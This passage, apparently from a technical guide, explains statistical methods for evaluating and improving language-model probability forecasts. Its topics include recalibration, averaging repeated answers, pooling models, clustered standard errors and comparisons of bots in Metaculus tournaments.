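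A correction can also come from theory instead of data. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that runs ten agents on each question and combines their answers. They argue that language models hedge too much, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. They therefore set a to √3, a value proposed in earlier research, and b to 0, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. They tested whether a fitted value would do better by comparing several versions on ForecastBench questions, using a plain average of ten forecasts.

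| Forecasts and test questions | Source of the correction | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket | Earlier questions from the same platforms | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | Earlier questions from the same platforms | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | Metaculus and Polymarket questions | 0.238 | 0.251 |
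| Average of ten AIA forecasts, ForecastBench | Fixed in advance (a = √3) | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| Average of ten AIA forecasts, ForecastBench | All the other test questions | 0.1140 | 0.1071 |
| Average of ten AIA forecasts, ForecastBench | A different set of questions | 0.1140 | 0.1104 |

The fixed value did almost as well as one fitted to the test set, and better than one fitted to another set of questions. But √3 would not suit every model. The raw forecasts that Dai and colleagues studied were too extreme, so moving them further toward 0% and 100% would have made them worse. The difference may be partly because the AIA forecasts are averages. When agents disagree, their average is usually less extreme than the most confident answers among them. The direction of the correction therefore has to be established for each system, including how it combines its answers.

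The Kalshi result shows that a correction can fail on a different kind of question. For Qwen3-32B, the curve fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions raised ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and made the Brier score worse. A likely reason is that a larger share of the Kalshi questions resolved yes, so a curve fitted mostly to questions that resolved no would push the probabilities too low. A correction can also fail when it is applied to a new version of the model.

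More flexible curves have not clearly done better. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, and usually produces a series of steps. For Claude Sonnet 4, it gave the same Brier score as Platt scaling, 0.129. For the AIA forecasts it did worse, scoring 0.1097 when fitted to the other test questions and 0.1134 when fitted to a different set. A more flexible curve fits noise more easily, so it needs more data.

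To improve discrimination as well, a correction has to use more than the original probability. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to read the question and the first model's forecast and produce a new probability. They trained it on both outcomes and human forecasts. It could therefore raise one 30% forecast and lower another, which no single curve can do. The correction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742 and improved its Brier score to 0.125. On the Kalshi questions, it lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE to 0.059, whereas Platt scaling had raised it.

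## Asking the same question many times and pooling several models

Recalibration corrects errors that a model repeats from question to question. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces errors that vary from run to run, and it requires no record of past outcomes. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots in its tournaments combine several forecasts. Metaculus' own bots forecast each question five times with the same prompt and submit an aggregate.

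### What averaging removes

Suppose a model answers the same question twice, with 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, so their mean is 0.10. The average answer, 70%, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two answers, since each lies 0.1 from their average and 0.1² is 0.01. The same relation holds for any number of answers to one question:

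mean Brier score of the single answers = Brier score of their average + variance of the answers

To derive it, write each answer's error as its distance from the average answer plus the average answer's distance from the outcome, then square the sum and average over the answers. The cross terms cancel because the distances from the average add up to zero. (The variance here divides by the number of answers, not by that number minus one.)

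The variance does not depend on the outcome. If the event had not happened, the single answers would have scored 0.50 on average and the average answer 0.49, so the gain would again be 0.01. A researcher can therefore calculate, before the question resolves, how much averaging will improve the score. The gain is relative to the single answers' average score, not the best one. The answer of 80% scored 0.04, much better than the average answer, but nobody could have known beforehand to choose it.

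### The error that all the answers share

Suppose an event has a true chance of 40%, while a model's answers scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected penalty for a single answer is 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.10. Averaging K answers reduces it to 0.09 + 0.01/K, which is 0.091 with ten answers and never falls below 0.09. Repeating the question gives a good estimate of the 10-point scatter but no information about the 30-point error, so close agreement between the answers is evidence only that the model is stable.

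The WorldAtlas question in Murphy's test of BLF illustrates how both kinds of error arise. All five trials started at 50% and fell at first, because early searches suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. They then diverged as each followed different leads. The trial that found the static maps had first risen to 65% because of the president's executive order and stayed there for seven steps. The other four trials never found the maps. More trials would have made the average steadier, but if four runs in five miss an important fact, the average will barely reflect it.

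Shared errors can also come from the training data, from a misleading article that every run finds, or from the prompt. A reminder to give extra weight to the status quo, for example, moves all the answers in the same direction.

### How much repeated answers add to a track record

Suppose a researcher asks N unrelated questions K times each and averages the Brier scores of all the answers. The standard error of that average is:

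√(σ²between / N + σ²within / (NK))

σ between is the standard deviation of the questions' long-run average scores, which differ because some questions are harder and some outcomes are surprising. σ within is the standard deviation of the scores of repeated answers to one question. Raising K shrinks only the second term. The table uses 0.20 for σ between and 0.10 for σ within.

| Questions | Answers per question | Standard error |
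|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0224 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0202 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.0200 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0145 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0071 |

Asking a model each of 100 questions ten times instead of once barely reduces the standard error of its average Brier score. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.0071, about a third of the correct value. If the average score were 0.23, the model would appear to be nearly three standard errors better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The real margin would be about one standard error, which could easily be luck.

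The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, gives another way to see this. In the example, the scores of two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, because 0.04 of the total variance of 0.05 lies between questions. The effective number of observations among K answers with correlation ρ is:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Ten answers to the same question with a correlation of 0.8 hold as much information as 1.22 independent answers, so the 1,000 answers, ten to each of 100 questions, hold as much as 122 independent ones. Even 122 is an overestimate if the outcomes of different questions depend on one another.

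The safe procedure is to average within each question and then treat each question as one observation. Schröder and colleagues did this with their World Cup forecasts, which included 84 forecasts per match but covered only 104 matches. To compare two models or two conditions, they calculated one difference per match and tested whether the average of the 104 differences could be zero.

Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because a hard question is hard for both models and most of the effect of its difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. Suppose the difference between the models' long-run scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions, and each model's score on a question still varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.015 if each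 model answers once and 0.0067 if each answers ten times. Repetition more than halves the uncertainty of the comparison, whereas it reduced the uncertainty of a single model's score by only a tenth.

Repetition is also cheap. Murphy ran five trials on each of 400 questions for about $230, which is less than 12 cents per trial.

### Mean, median or average log odds

The simplest way to combine answers is to take their mean. Two common alternatives are to take the median or to convert each probability to log odds, average those, and convert the result back to a probability. The three methods differ most when one answer is far from the rest. In an example adapted from Murphy, a model answers 10% four times and 80% once.

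| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if the event does not happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 0.058 | 0.578 |
| Average of log odds | 19% | 0.034 | 0.664 |
| Median | 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Average score of the single answers | – | 0.136 | 0.656 |

The median ignores the 80%, which is useful if the model misread a date in that run, and harmful if only that run found an important fact, as in the WorldAtlas example. Averaging the log odds gives more influence to answers near 0% and 100%. It combines answers of 1% and 50% into about 9%, while their mean is 25.5%. An answer of exactly 0% would make the combined forecast 0% whatever the other answers were, so this method needs limits on how close answers can be to 0% or 100%.

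Averaging probabilities is guaranteed to improve on the single answers' average Brier score. Murphy argues that averaging log odds always improves on the average score too, but this is guaranteed only for log loss, not for the Brier score. In the last column of the table, the average of log odds scores 0.664, slightly worse than the single answers' 0.656.

The average of log odds did slightly better than the mean for BLF, and Murphy made it the default. The test used the 400 autumn questions from ForecastBench, with no market prices in the prompts and no recalibration.

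| How BLF's trials were combined | Brier Index relative to the default |
|---|---|
| Average log odds of five trials (the default) | 0 |
| Average log odds of three trials | −0.2 |
| Mean of five trials | −0.2 |
| Mean of three trials | −0.3 |
| Median of five trials | −0.4 |
| A single trial | −1.2 |

The choice of pooling method matters less than having more than one trial. Pooling five trials raised the index by 1.8 points on market questions and 0.6 on dataset questions. Together, these gains correspond to a useful but modest improvement of about 0.007 in the Brier score. In a separate test, removing BLF's web search lowered the index by 4.6 points, and replacing its step-by-step search with a single batch of searches lowered it by 3.8.

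Returns diminish within the first five trials, although Murphy sees no sign of this. Going from one trial to three gained 1.0 point, but going from three to five gained only 0.2. This is expected because the random part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K for K trials. Five trials remove 80% of it, so more trials could add at most a quarter of what the first five gained.

A language model can also combine the forecasts, with mixed results. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read and weigh all the individual forecasts and give a final estimate, it did substantially worse than the plain mean. The model's written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers. They then had a supervisor model look for points on which the agents disagreed, search for evidence to settle them, and only then give a probability. In their tests this beat the mean, probably because the supervisor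 could add information that some of the agents had missed. Murphy briefly tried a similar method on ForecastBench questions and found it worse than the mean. The plain mean is therefore a sensible starting point, and a supervisor is worth adopting only if it beats the mean on the developer's own questions.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Averaging calibrated forecasts usually produces a forecast that is too close to 50%. Suppose half of the events in some set happen, and two forecasters each have a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each answers 70% or 30%, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both answer 70%, the mean, the median and the average of log odds are all 70% too. But two clues that agree are stronger evidence than one. The odds multiply, from 7:3 to 49:9, so these events happen 84% of the time. Events that both forecasters put at 30% happen 16%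 of the time.

The same thing happens whenever calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree. The variance of their mean forecast across questions is smaller than the average variance of their individual forecasts, but its covariance with the outcomes equals the average of their covariances. The mean's calibration curve is therefore steeper than the diagonal.

The right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had the same clue, their agreement would add nothing and the combined forecast should be 70%. Repeated runs of one model share its training and usually much of the evidence, so they need a smaller correction than forecasters with separate sources.

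The √3 correction that Alur and colleagues use turns 70% into 81%, close to the 84% in the example. They suspect that training on human ratings of answers makes the models' forecasts too close to 50%, but averaging the forecasts of ten agents that search separately could produce some of this effect even if each agent were calibrated.

Murphy tried the opposite correction, moving the combined forecast toward 50% when the trials disagreed. On 113 questions from Metaculus's 2025 tournament, this improved the Baseline score by 3 to 7 points, mainly by making confident wrong forecasts less extreme. On ForecastBench, tuning the same way resulted in no correction. A model's single answers are often too extreme, and averaging several can reduce this by roughly the right amount, too little or too much.

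### Contradictions that appear before the outcome

Forecasts can't be scored until their outcomes are known, but a researcher can check immediately whether a model's answers contradict each other. For example, a model might be asked whether OpenAI would file its registration statement before March 15, 2026. It should give the same probability when the question is paraphrased. Its probabilities for the original question and the negated one, whether March 15 would arrive without a filing, should add up to 100%. It should never give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one.

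Suppose the model gives 70% to a filing and 45% to no filing. The second answer implies a 55% chance of a filing, so at least one of the two is wrong. Both answers lie 7.5 percentage points from their average of 62.5%, so by the variance formula their mean Brier score will be 0.0056 worse than the score of 62.5%, whether or not OpenAI files. In general, if two probabilities for the same event differ by d, their mean Brier score is (d/2)² worse than the score of their average.

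Some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a gap of 15 points is not unusual. With five answers to each wording, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 6 points. A 15-point gap between the averages would then be fairly good evidence that the wording matters.

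Asking both a question and its opposite can reveal a model's lean toward "yes". Such a model might give a 60% chance that a filing will happen and also a 60% chance that it won't. Asking only the first question a hundred times would not expose the lean, because the lean raises every answer equally. The second answer implies a 40% chance of a filing, and averaging that with the first answer gives 50%. This removes the lean if it is equally strong in both wordings.

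The different wordings of a question have to describe exactly the same event. A filing on March 15 counts as "by March 15" but not as "before March 15", so if a model gives these two questions slightly different probabilities, it may be responding correctly to the difference in meaning.

Passing the tests is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster that always answers 50% never contradicts itself on paraphrases or negations, and a model that consistently gives 70% to an event with a 40% chance also passes. Failing is stronger evidence of inaccuracy, because contradictory probabilities cannot all be right.

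The football forecasts of Schröder and colleagues allow other checks of this kind. The probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win must add up to 100%, and the teams' probabilities of reaching the semifinals must add up to 400%, because four teams do. A team that wins a knockout match within 90 minutes advances, so the probability of advancing cannot be lower than the probability of winning in that time. The researchers' software rescaled match probabilities whose sum was slightly off 100%, but it also stored the original answers, which are needed to check how often a model's probabilities failed to add up.

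Schröder and colleagues also varied the order of the task, asking for the exact score first in some runs and the probabilities first in others. The average Brier score differed by only 0.0008 between the two orders. Asking for the probabilities first produced 4 percentage points more predicted draws, although the average probability of a draw fell by 0.2 points. These results can both hold because 1–1 can be the most likely single score even in a match that the home team will probably win. The probability of a home win is spread over many different scores.

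### Pooling different models

Different models have different training data and developers, so one might expect their errors to cancel better than those of repeated runs. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between the errors. If n models are equally accurate and any two have an error correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of their average, as a share of one model's, is:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

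With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.82, so the ten models count as about 1.2 independent ones, by the same formula as for ten repeated answers.

| Error correlation | Two models | Ten models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding a second model gives nearly half of the improvement possible from pooling any number of them. Finding models with less similar errors helps more than adding further models of the same kind. Two models with an error correlation of 0.5 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.8.

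The recent World Cup forecasts show how similar leading models are. Schröder and colleagues compared seven models from different developers on the same matches under the same conditions. The models' probabilities had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, on a scale from 0 to 2 for three outcomes. By the variance formula, a typical forecast was therefore only about 4 percentage points from the group's average for each outcome. After correction for multiple tests, the average's score did not differ significantly from that of any of the seven models. Web search improved the score by about 0.023, five times as much as pooling did.

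The correlation of 0.943 is between the models' forecasts, not their errors (the differences between forecast and outcome). Accurate forecasters should largely agree, since they all recognize a strong favorite. The gain from pooling gives a rough estimate of the error correlation. The seven models' Brier scores averaged about 0.524 a day before kickoff, so pooling reduced the squared error by about 0.9%, which implies an error correlation of about 0.99 under the formula above. The same calculation for the mean of Murphy's five BLF trials gives roughly 0.94. By these estimates, seven different models had more similar errors on football than five runs of one system had on ForecastBench. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and each BLF run searched the web separately.

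Neither figure shows that the models share misconceptions. Much of the distance between a forecast and an outcome comes from chance in the event itself, which is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who both knew the exact probability of every match would have an error correlation of 1 and nothing to gain from pooling. Pooling can reduce only a forecast's distance from the true probability, which nobody can observe for a real match. Researchers could measure that distance directly in a simulated world that they can replay many times, as in *ForecastBench-Sim*.

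Other evidence suggests that pooling helps only when the members really differ. Murphy found no benefit from combining models with the same architecture, and contrasted this with an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which a pool of 12 diverse models matched the accuracy of a human crowd. Alur and colleagues combined their system with market prices on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. Their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the combination was more accurate than either. A weaker forecaster can thus improve a stronger one if it has information that the stronger one lacks. But Vaticinus Research found that leading models added almost nothing to market prices on ForecastBench.

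Whether averaging two forecasters beats using the stronger one alone also depends on how much worse the weaker one is. Suppose the stronger forecaster has a Brier score of 0.09 and the weaker one 0.109, so their typical errors are 0.30 and 0.33. Giving the weaker one a small weight helps if the correlation between their errors is below 0.30/0.33, or 0.91. Giving both equal weight helps only if the correlation is below about 0.81. With a correlation of 0.95, the equal-weight average would score about 0.097, which is better than the average of the two scores but worse than the stronger forecaster's score.

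### Team size in the Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus tested pools of different sizes in its spring 2026 tournament. It ranked the bots on questions that its professional forecasters did not answer, formed teams from the top of that ranking, and compared each team with the professionals on the 99 questions that both had answered. Ranking the bots on those 99 questions instead would have favored bots that got lucky on them, making the teams look better than they were. For yes/no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

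The top bot alone scored −4.51 points per question against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In relative terms, the teams typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 2% lower than the professionals did, compared with more than 4% lower for the top bot. The team of four scored best, but the differences among teams of two to ten were well within the range of chance. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then leveled off at around 50 bots.

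The pattern was the same in the summer season, when more bots competed. According to Wilson, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The full group typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

Larger teams did worse mainly because their additional members were weaker. The median limits the effect of a few wild forecasts, but not of a majority of mediocre ones. Many of the bots were also near-duplicates. In spring, 65 of them were Metaculus's own and used the same prompt, and eleven of those ran DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. A large group of similar bots can pull the median toward their shared forecast while adding little independent information.

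The best bots also used similar models. In a survey of outside developers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. This may partly explain why teams of ten did no better than teams of two. Some developers try to add variety. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, includes Grok because its forecasts correlate weakly with those of the other models, and takes the median of their forecasts. It finished 11th, but one bot's rank can't show whether Grok helped.

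Variety can also come from using different research sources. Tournament winners used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other entrants, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Winners may have used more sources partly because they put more effort into their bots. Metaculus suggests that future tests should combine strong bots that complement one another, since choosing bots by overall score can leave out one that is excellent on one kind of question but poor on the rest.

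## Related questions and the size of the evidence

Asking a model the same question again adds no outcomes to its track record. Different questions do add outcomes, but these may depend on one another, so a thousand resolved questions can provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones, or even fewer.

Metaculus gave an example of related questions in 2024, when it explained how it would compare bots with people. It was asking a separate yes/no question for each of 15 countries about whether the country would confirm infections with clade I mpox, one of the two main types of the virus, before January 1, 2025. Metaculus expected most of the answers to agree, because the disease would either spread to many countries or remain contained.

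Suppose a forecaster gives each of 15 countries a 10% chance of having infections, and this is right. The Brier score for a country is 0.01 if it has no infections and 0.81 if it has any, so the expected score is 0.09. If the 15 outcomes were independent, the average score would typically be within about 0.06 of that. If all 15 countries always had the same outcome, the average would have a 90% chance of being 0.01 and a 10% chance of being 0.81. The 15 questions would then provide no more evidence about the forecaster than a single question. The real case is between these two, because predicting which countries the disease will reach first still takes some skill.

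### How questions come to be related

Like the mpox questions, many questions about elections and wars share a cause. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) examines 32 Polymarket markets that come from only eight cases. Twelve concern the United States and Venezuela, and six the United States and Iran. Part of the analysis treats the 32 markets as independent, but that part's main conclusion also holds after a correction for the grouping.

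Overlapping time periods have a similar effect. A ForecastBench dataset question has up to eight resolution dates, and the periods all start on the same day. If a share price moves randomly, the questions of whether it will be higher after 30 days and after 90 days have the same answer about 70% of the time, because the first 30 days belong to both periods. In Murphy's test of BLF, the share price of the food company Campbell's was below its starting level on all three resolution dates that had passed. The test's 791 outcomes came from 400 questions, of which only 355 were distinct because 45 appeared in both rounds.

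Templates also create related questions. Paleka and colleagues list just nine templates behind all of ForecastBench's dataset questions. One is for questions about whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. If the due date is unusually warm across France, the answer will tend to be no for most stations. Murphy found an average correlation of 0.93 between the stations' temperatures. Part of this correlation comes from the seasons, which a forecaster can predict, so forecasters' scores may be much less correlated.

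Another template in Murphy's test produced 20 questions about whether a vaccine would exist for a particular disease by a given date, and all of them resolved no. The diseases have little to do with each other, but knowing how slowly vaccines are developed is enough to do well on all 20 questions. Because the questions mostly test this one piece of knowledge, they are weak evidence about how a model would do on other topics.

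ForecastBench's original design had a further source of dependence. According to a conference presentation by ForecastBench (2025), each model gave about 11,250 forecasts per round, which breaks down as follows:

| Type of question | Questions | Forecasts per question | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Pair of market questions | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Dataset | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |
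| Pair of dataset questions | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |

Karger and colleagues explain that the pairs combine questions from the same round. The outcomes of the single questions therefore determine those of the pairs, so the 11,250 forecasts depend on at most 2,250 separate outcomes, and 2,000 of these come from only 250 dataset questions. The 9,000 forecasts on pairs test whether a model understands how two events are related, but they add no new observations.

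### Standard errors by cluster

The usual remedy is to sort related questions into clusters and treat each cluster as one independent draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of an average score. In a slightly rearranged form, with n for the number of questions, it is:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

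A question's deviation is its score minus the overall average. Suppose a model's Brier scores on three questions about one election are all 0.2 worse than its average. If we treated the questions as independent, they would add 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, to the sum under the root. As a cluster, they add (3 × 0.2)², or 0.36. If the deviations within a cluster have different signs, they partly cancel and the cluster adds less. The analyst must choose the clusters but doesn't need to guess how strongly the questions in them are correlated.

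The adjustment can be large. When Miller applied it to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the 9,622 questions provided about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for a second reading test.

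Resampling by cluster gives similar results and also works for measures that are not simple averages, such as the Brier Index. The analyst randomly draws as many clusters as the original data contains, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the recalculated scores shows how much the original could vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for questions with several paraphrases each. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

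Some of the results on BLF depend on what was resampled. When Murphy compared BLF with other systems and with the baseline that uses no language model, he resampled individual outcomes, so the three dates of one dataset question counted as three independent observations. Murphy acknowledges that this ignores the dependence between dates. BLF's 4.5-point lead over the baseline on dataset questions had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a lead that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests. A p-value of exactly 0.001 would rise to about 0.02 if the results for the three dates had a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.06 if the correlation were 1. The lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value suggests. Murphy avoided this problem in the tests of BLF's individual components by resampling whole questions.

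It is often unclear how wide the clusters should be. Clustering by question accounts for the overlapping dates but not for the weather that 20 stations share. Clustering by forecasting round would account for both, but Murphy's test had only two rounds, and neither method is reliable with so few clusters. Resampling can fail badly on small samples, as Metaculus found with a bot that had answered the equivalent of only five independent questions. Resampling gave a 95% interval of −4 to 10 for the bot's average score against the Pros, while a t-test, which allows for the small sample, gave −115 to 130.

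Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates one number for how much the clusters differ and applies it to all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is only an approximation when some clusters are much more closely related than others, and suggests checking the model's results against Miller's formula.

### The design effect

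Before collecting any forecasts, a researcher can estimate the loss of evidence from the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. If every cluster has m questions and the scores of any two questions in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

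The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect, just as for repeated answers to one question. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions. If they had come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect would have been 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2, and the 297 questions would have counted as about 149 independent ones. The next table shows the same calculation for 1,000 questions.

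| Questions per cluster | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 833 | 500 | 357 |
| 8 | 588 | 222 | 137 |
| 15 | 417 | 125 | 74 |

Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions in clusters of 15 provide less than half as much evidence as a thousand independent questions.

The size of the evidence depends on the correlation between scores, which can differ between forecasters on the same questions. For example, someone who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25, however closely the outcomes are related. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) collected forecasts at several dates for each of 65 prediction markets. The correlation within a market ranged from 0.008 for one model to 0.141 for another. With eight forecasts per market, those values would give design effects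 of 1.06 and 1.99. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a wider range of design effects, from 2.4 to 12.4, in an experiment where language models repeated each programming task 13 times. Borrowing a correlation from another study is therefore risky, and a researcher who has to do so should try several values.

### Metaculus's question weights

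Metaculus deals with related questions by giving them less weight. An independent question has a weight of 1. When Metaculus asks the same question again, the second version gets ½, the third ⅓ and so on, so a question asked four times counts as about 2.1 questions. For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will be above 0, above 1 and above 2, each question gets the weight:

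log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

With N = 3, each question has a weight of log₂ 4 / 4, or 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. Metaculus's example of a large group is 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship. Each has a weight of log₂ 65 / 65, or about 0.093, so the group counts as about 5.9 questions.

We can use the design effect to find out what correlation these weights imply.

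| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

Under the formula, two related questions always count as nearly identical and 64 as only loosely connected, though nothing in their subject matter requires this. Metaculus calls the weights reasonable for small groups, and the largest group in its 2024 tournament had six questions.

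Weighting changed that tournament's leaderboard considerably. As of September 22, 2024, Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot, mf-bot-1, ranked 13th without weights and 6th with them. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as 1.5 questions after weighting. RyansAGI, a bot by a Metaculus employee, fell from 18th to 36th although it had answered more than 100 questions. These bots are long out of date, but the example shows how much a ranking can depend on a few related questions.

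Choosing the weights takes judgment. For example, Metaculus asked about the popularity of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on September 1 and again on October 1. These questions were neither exact repeats nor logically linked, and Metaculus simply decided to give each a weight below 1. About 60% of the questions in the analysis had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Metaculus says that reasonable people could choose other weights and that its method misses some correlations between questions. It still considers rough weights much better than the usual practice of treating every question as independent.

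Unlike clustered standard errors, weights change the average score as well as its uncertainty. Someone who chose them after seeing the results could raise a favored bot's rank. Metaculus therefore planned to assign weights when it published the questions, starting with the last quarter of 2024.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in forecasting scores to question difficulty, based on about 24,000 forecasts by 12 versions of a forecasting system on the same 400 questions. Differences between the versions accounted for only 2.7%, though this share would probably be higher for a more varied set of forecasters. The remaining 35% came from variation between runs and from some versions doing better on particular questions.

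A paired comparison, which tests the average difference between two forecasters' scores on the same questions, removes most of the variation due to difficulty. If the two forecasters' average scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and their scores have a correlation of r across questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two models each answer 300 independent questions, and each model's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. Each average then has a standard error of 0.0115. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.0163. If they answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, that standard error falls to 0.0052. A difference of 0.012 is well within the range of chance with separate questions but statistically significant with shared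 ones. Separate sets would need ten times as many questions to give the same precision.

Such high correlations are plausible for language models because an unexpected outcome worsens every model's score. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever two models have answered the same questions.

A paired comparison still has to account for clustering. If two models gave nearly the same probabilities on every question that depended on an election, the result would affect both scores about equally and mostly cancel out. But if one model leaned toward the winner and the other toward the loser, the score differences on all those questions would favor the first model. The analyst should therefore calculate the differences first and then apply the cluster formula to them.

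Missing questions can also distort a comparison. In September 2024, Metaculus's bot mf-bot-3 was 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in a table that compared each bot with the Pros on questions both had answered. It had given a 1% chance that "Rockstar" would win a music award, while the median bot gave 62%. The song won, and mf-bot-3 got a Peer score of −383, enough to lower an average over 100 questions by almost four points. The Pros hadn't answered that question, so the second table excluded it.

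### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a paired comparison, the number of independent questions required is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two forecasters' scores, and d is the true average difference to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power.

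The result of Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament supplies a realistic value for s. On 99 shared questions, the team of the best bots scored 1.25 points per question below the Pros, and Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The calculation has three steps:

1. Half the width of the interval is 3.62 points. For 99 questions, a 95% interval extends about 1.98 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is about 1.82 points.
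2. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.1 points per question.
3. To detect a true gap of 1.25 points, n is therefore 2.8² × 18.1² / 1.25², or about 1,650 questions.

With 99 questions, the chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points was about 10%. A nonsignificant result was therefore likely whether or not the Pros were slightly better. Collecting the required 1,650 questions would take more than five years at 99 shared questions per season and three seasons a year. If the questions came in groups of three and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the requirement would double to about 3,300.

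The number of questions needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. About 100 questions are enough for a gap of five points, but the summer season's gap of 0.26 points would require about 38,000 if the scores varied as much as in spring.

These figures are approximate because s is itself an estimate. Metaculus found in 2024 that the differences between bots and Pros include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so one very bad forecast can change the estimate noticeably. Averaging several answers from each model reduces s somewhat.

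### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

The more entries a researcher tests, the more of them will look good by chance. Metaculus illustrates this with coins. A fair coin tossed five times has a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads every time, so five heads in a row is some evidence that a coin is biased. But among 100 fair coins tossed five times each, about three will land heads every time.

If all 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament were exactly as good as the Pros, and each was compared with them in a separate test at the 5% level, about four would appear significantly better. The same problem affects rankings. The leading bots' average scores had standard errors of about two points. If all 173 bots had been equally good, with that standard error and independent luck, the best would still have finished about five points above the average bot.

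The tournament is strong evidence that GreeneiBot2 and the runner-up were both much better than the typical bot. GreeneiBot2 finished almost 19 points above the average, far more than luck could explain. But the tournament is almost no evidence about which of the two was better, because they averaged 18.9 and 18.3 points per question, and each figure is uncertain by about four points or more.

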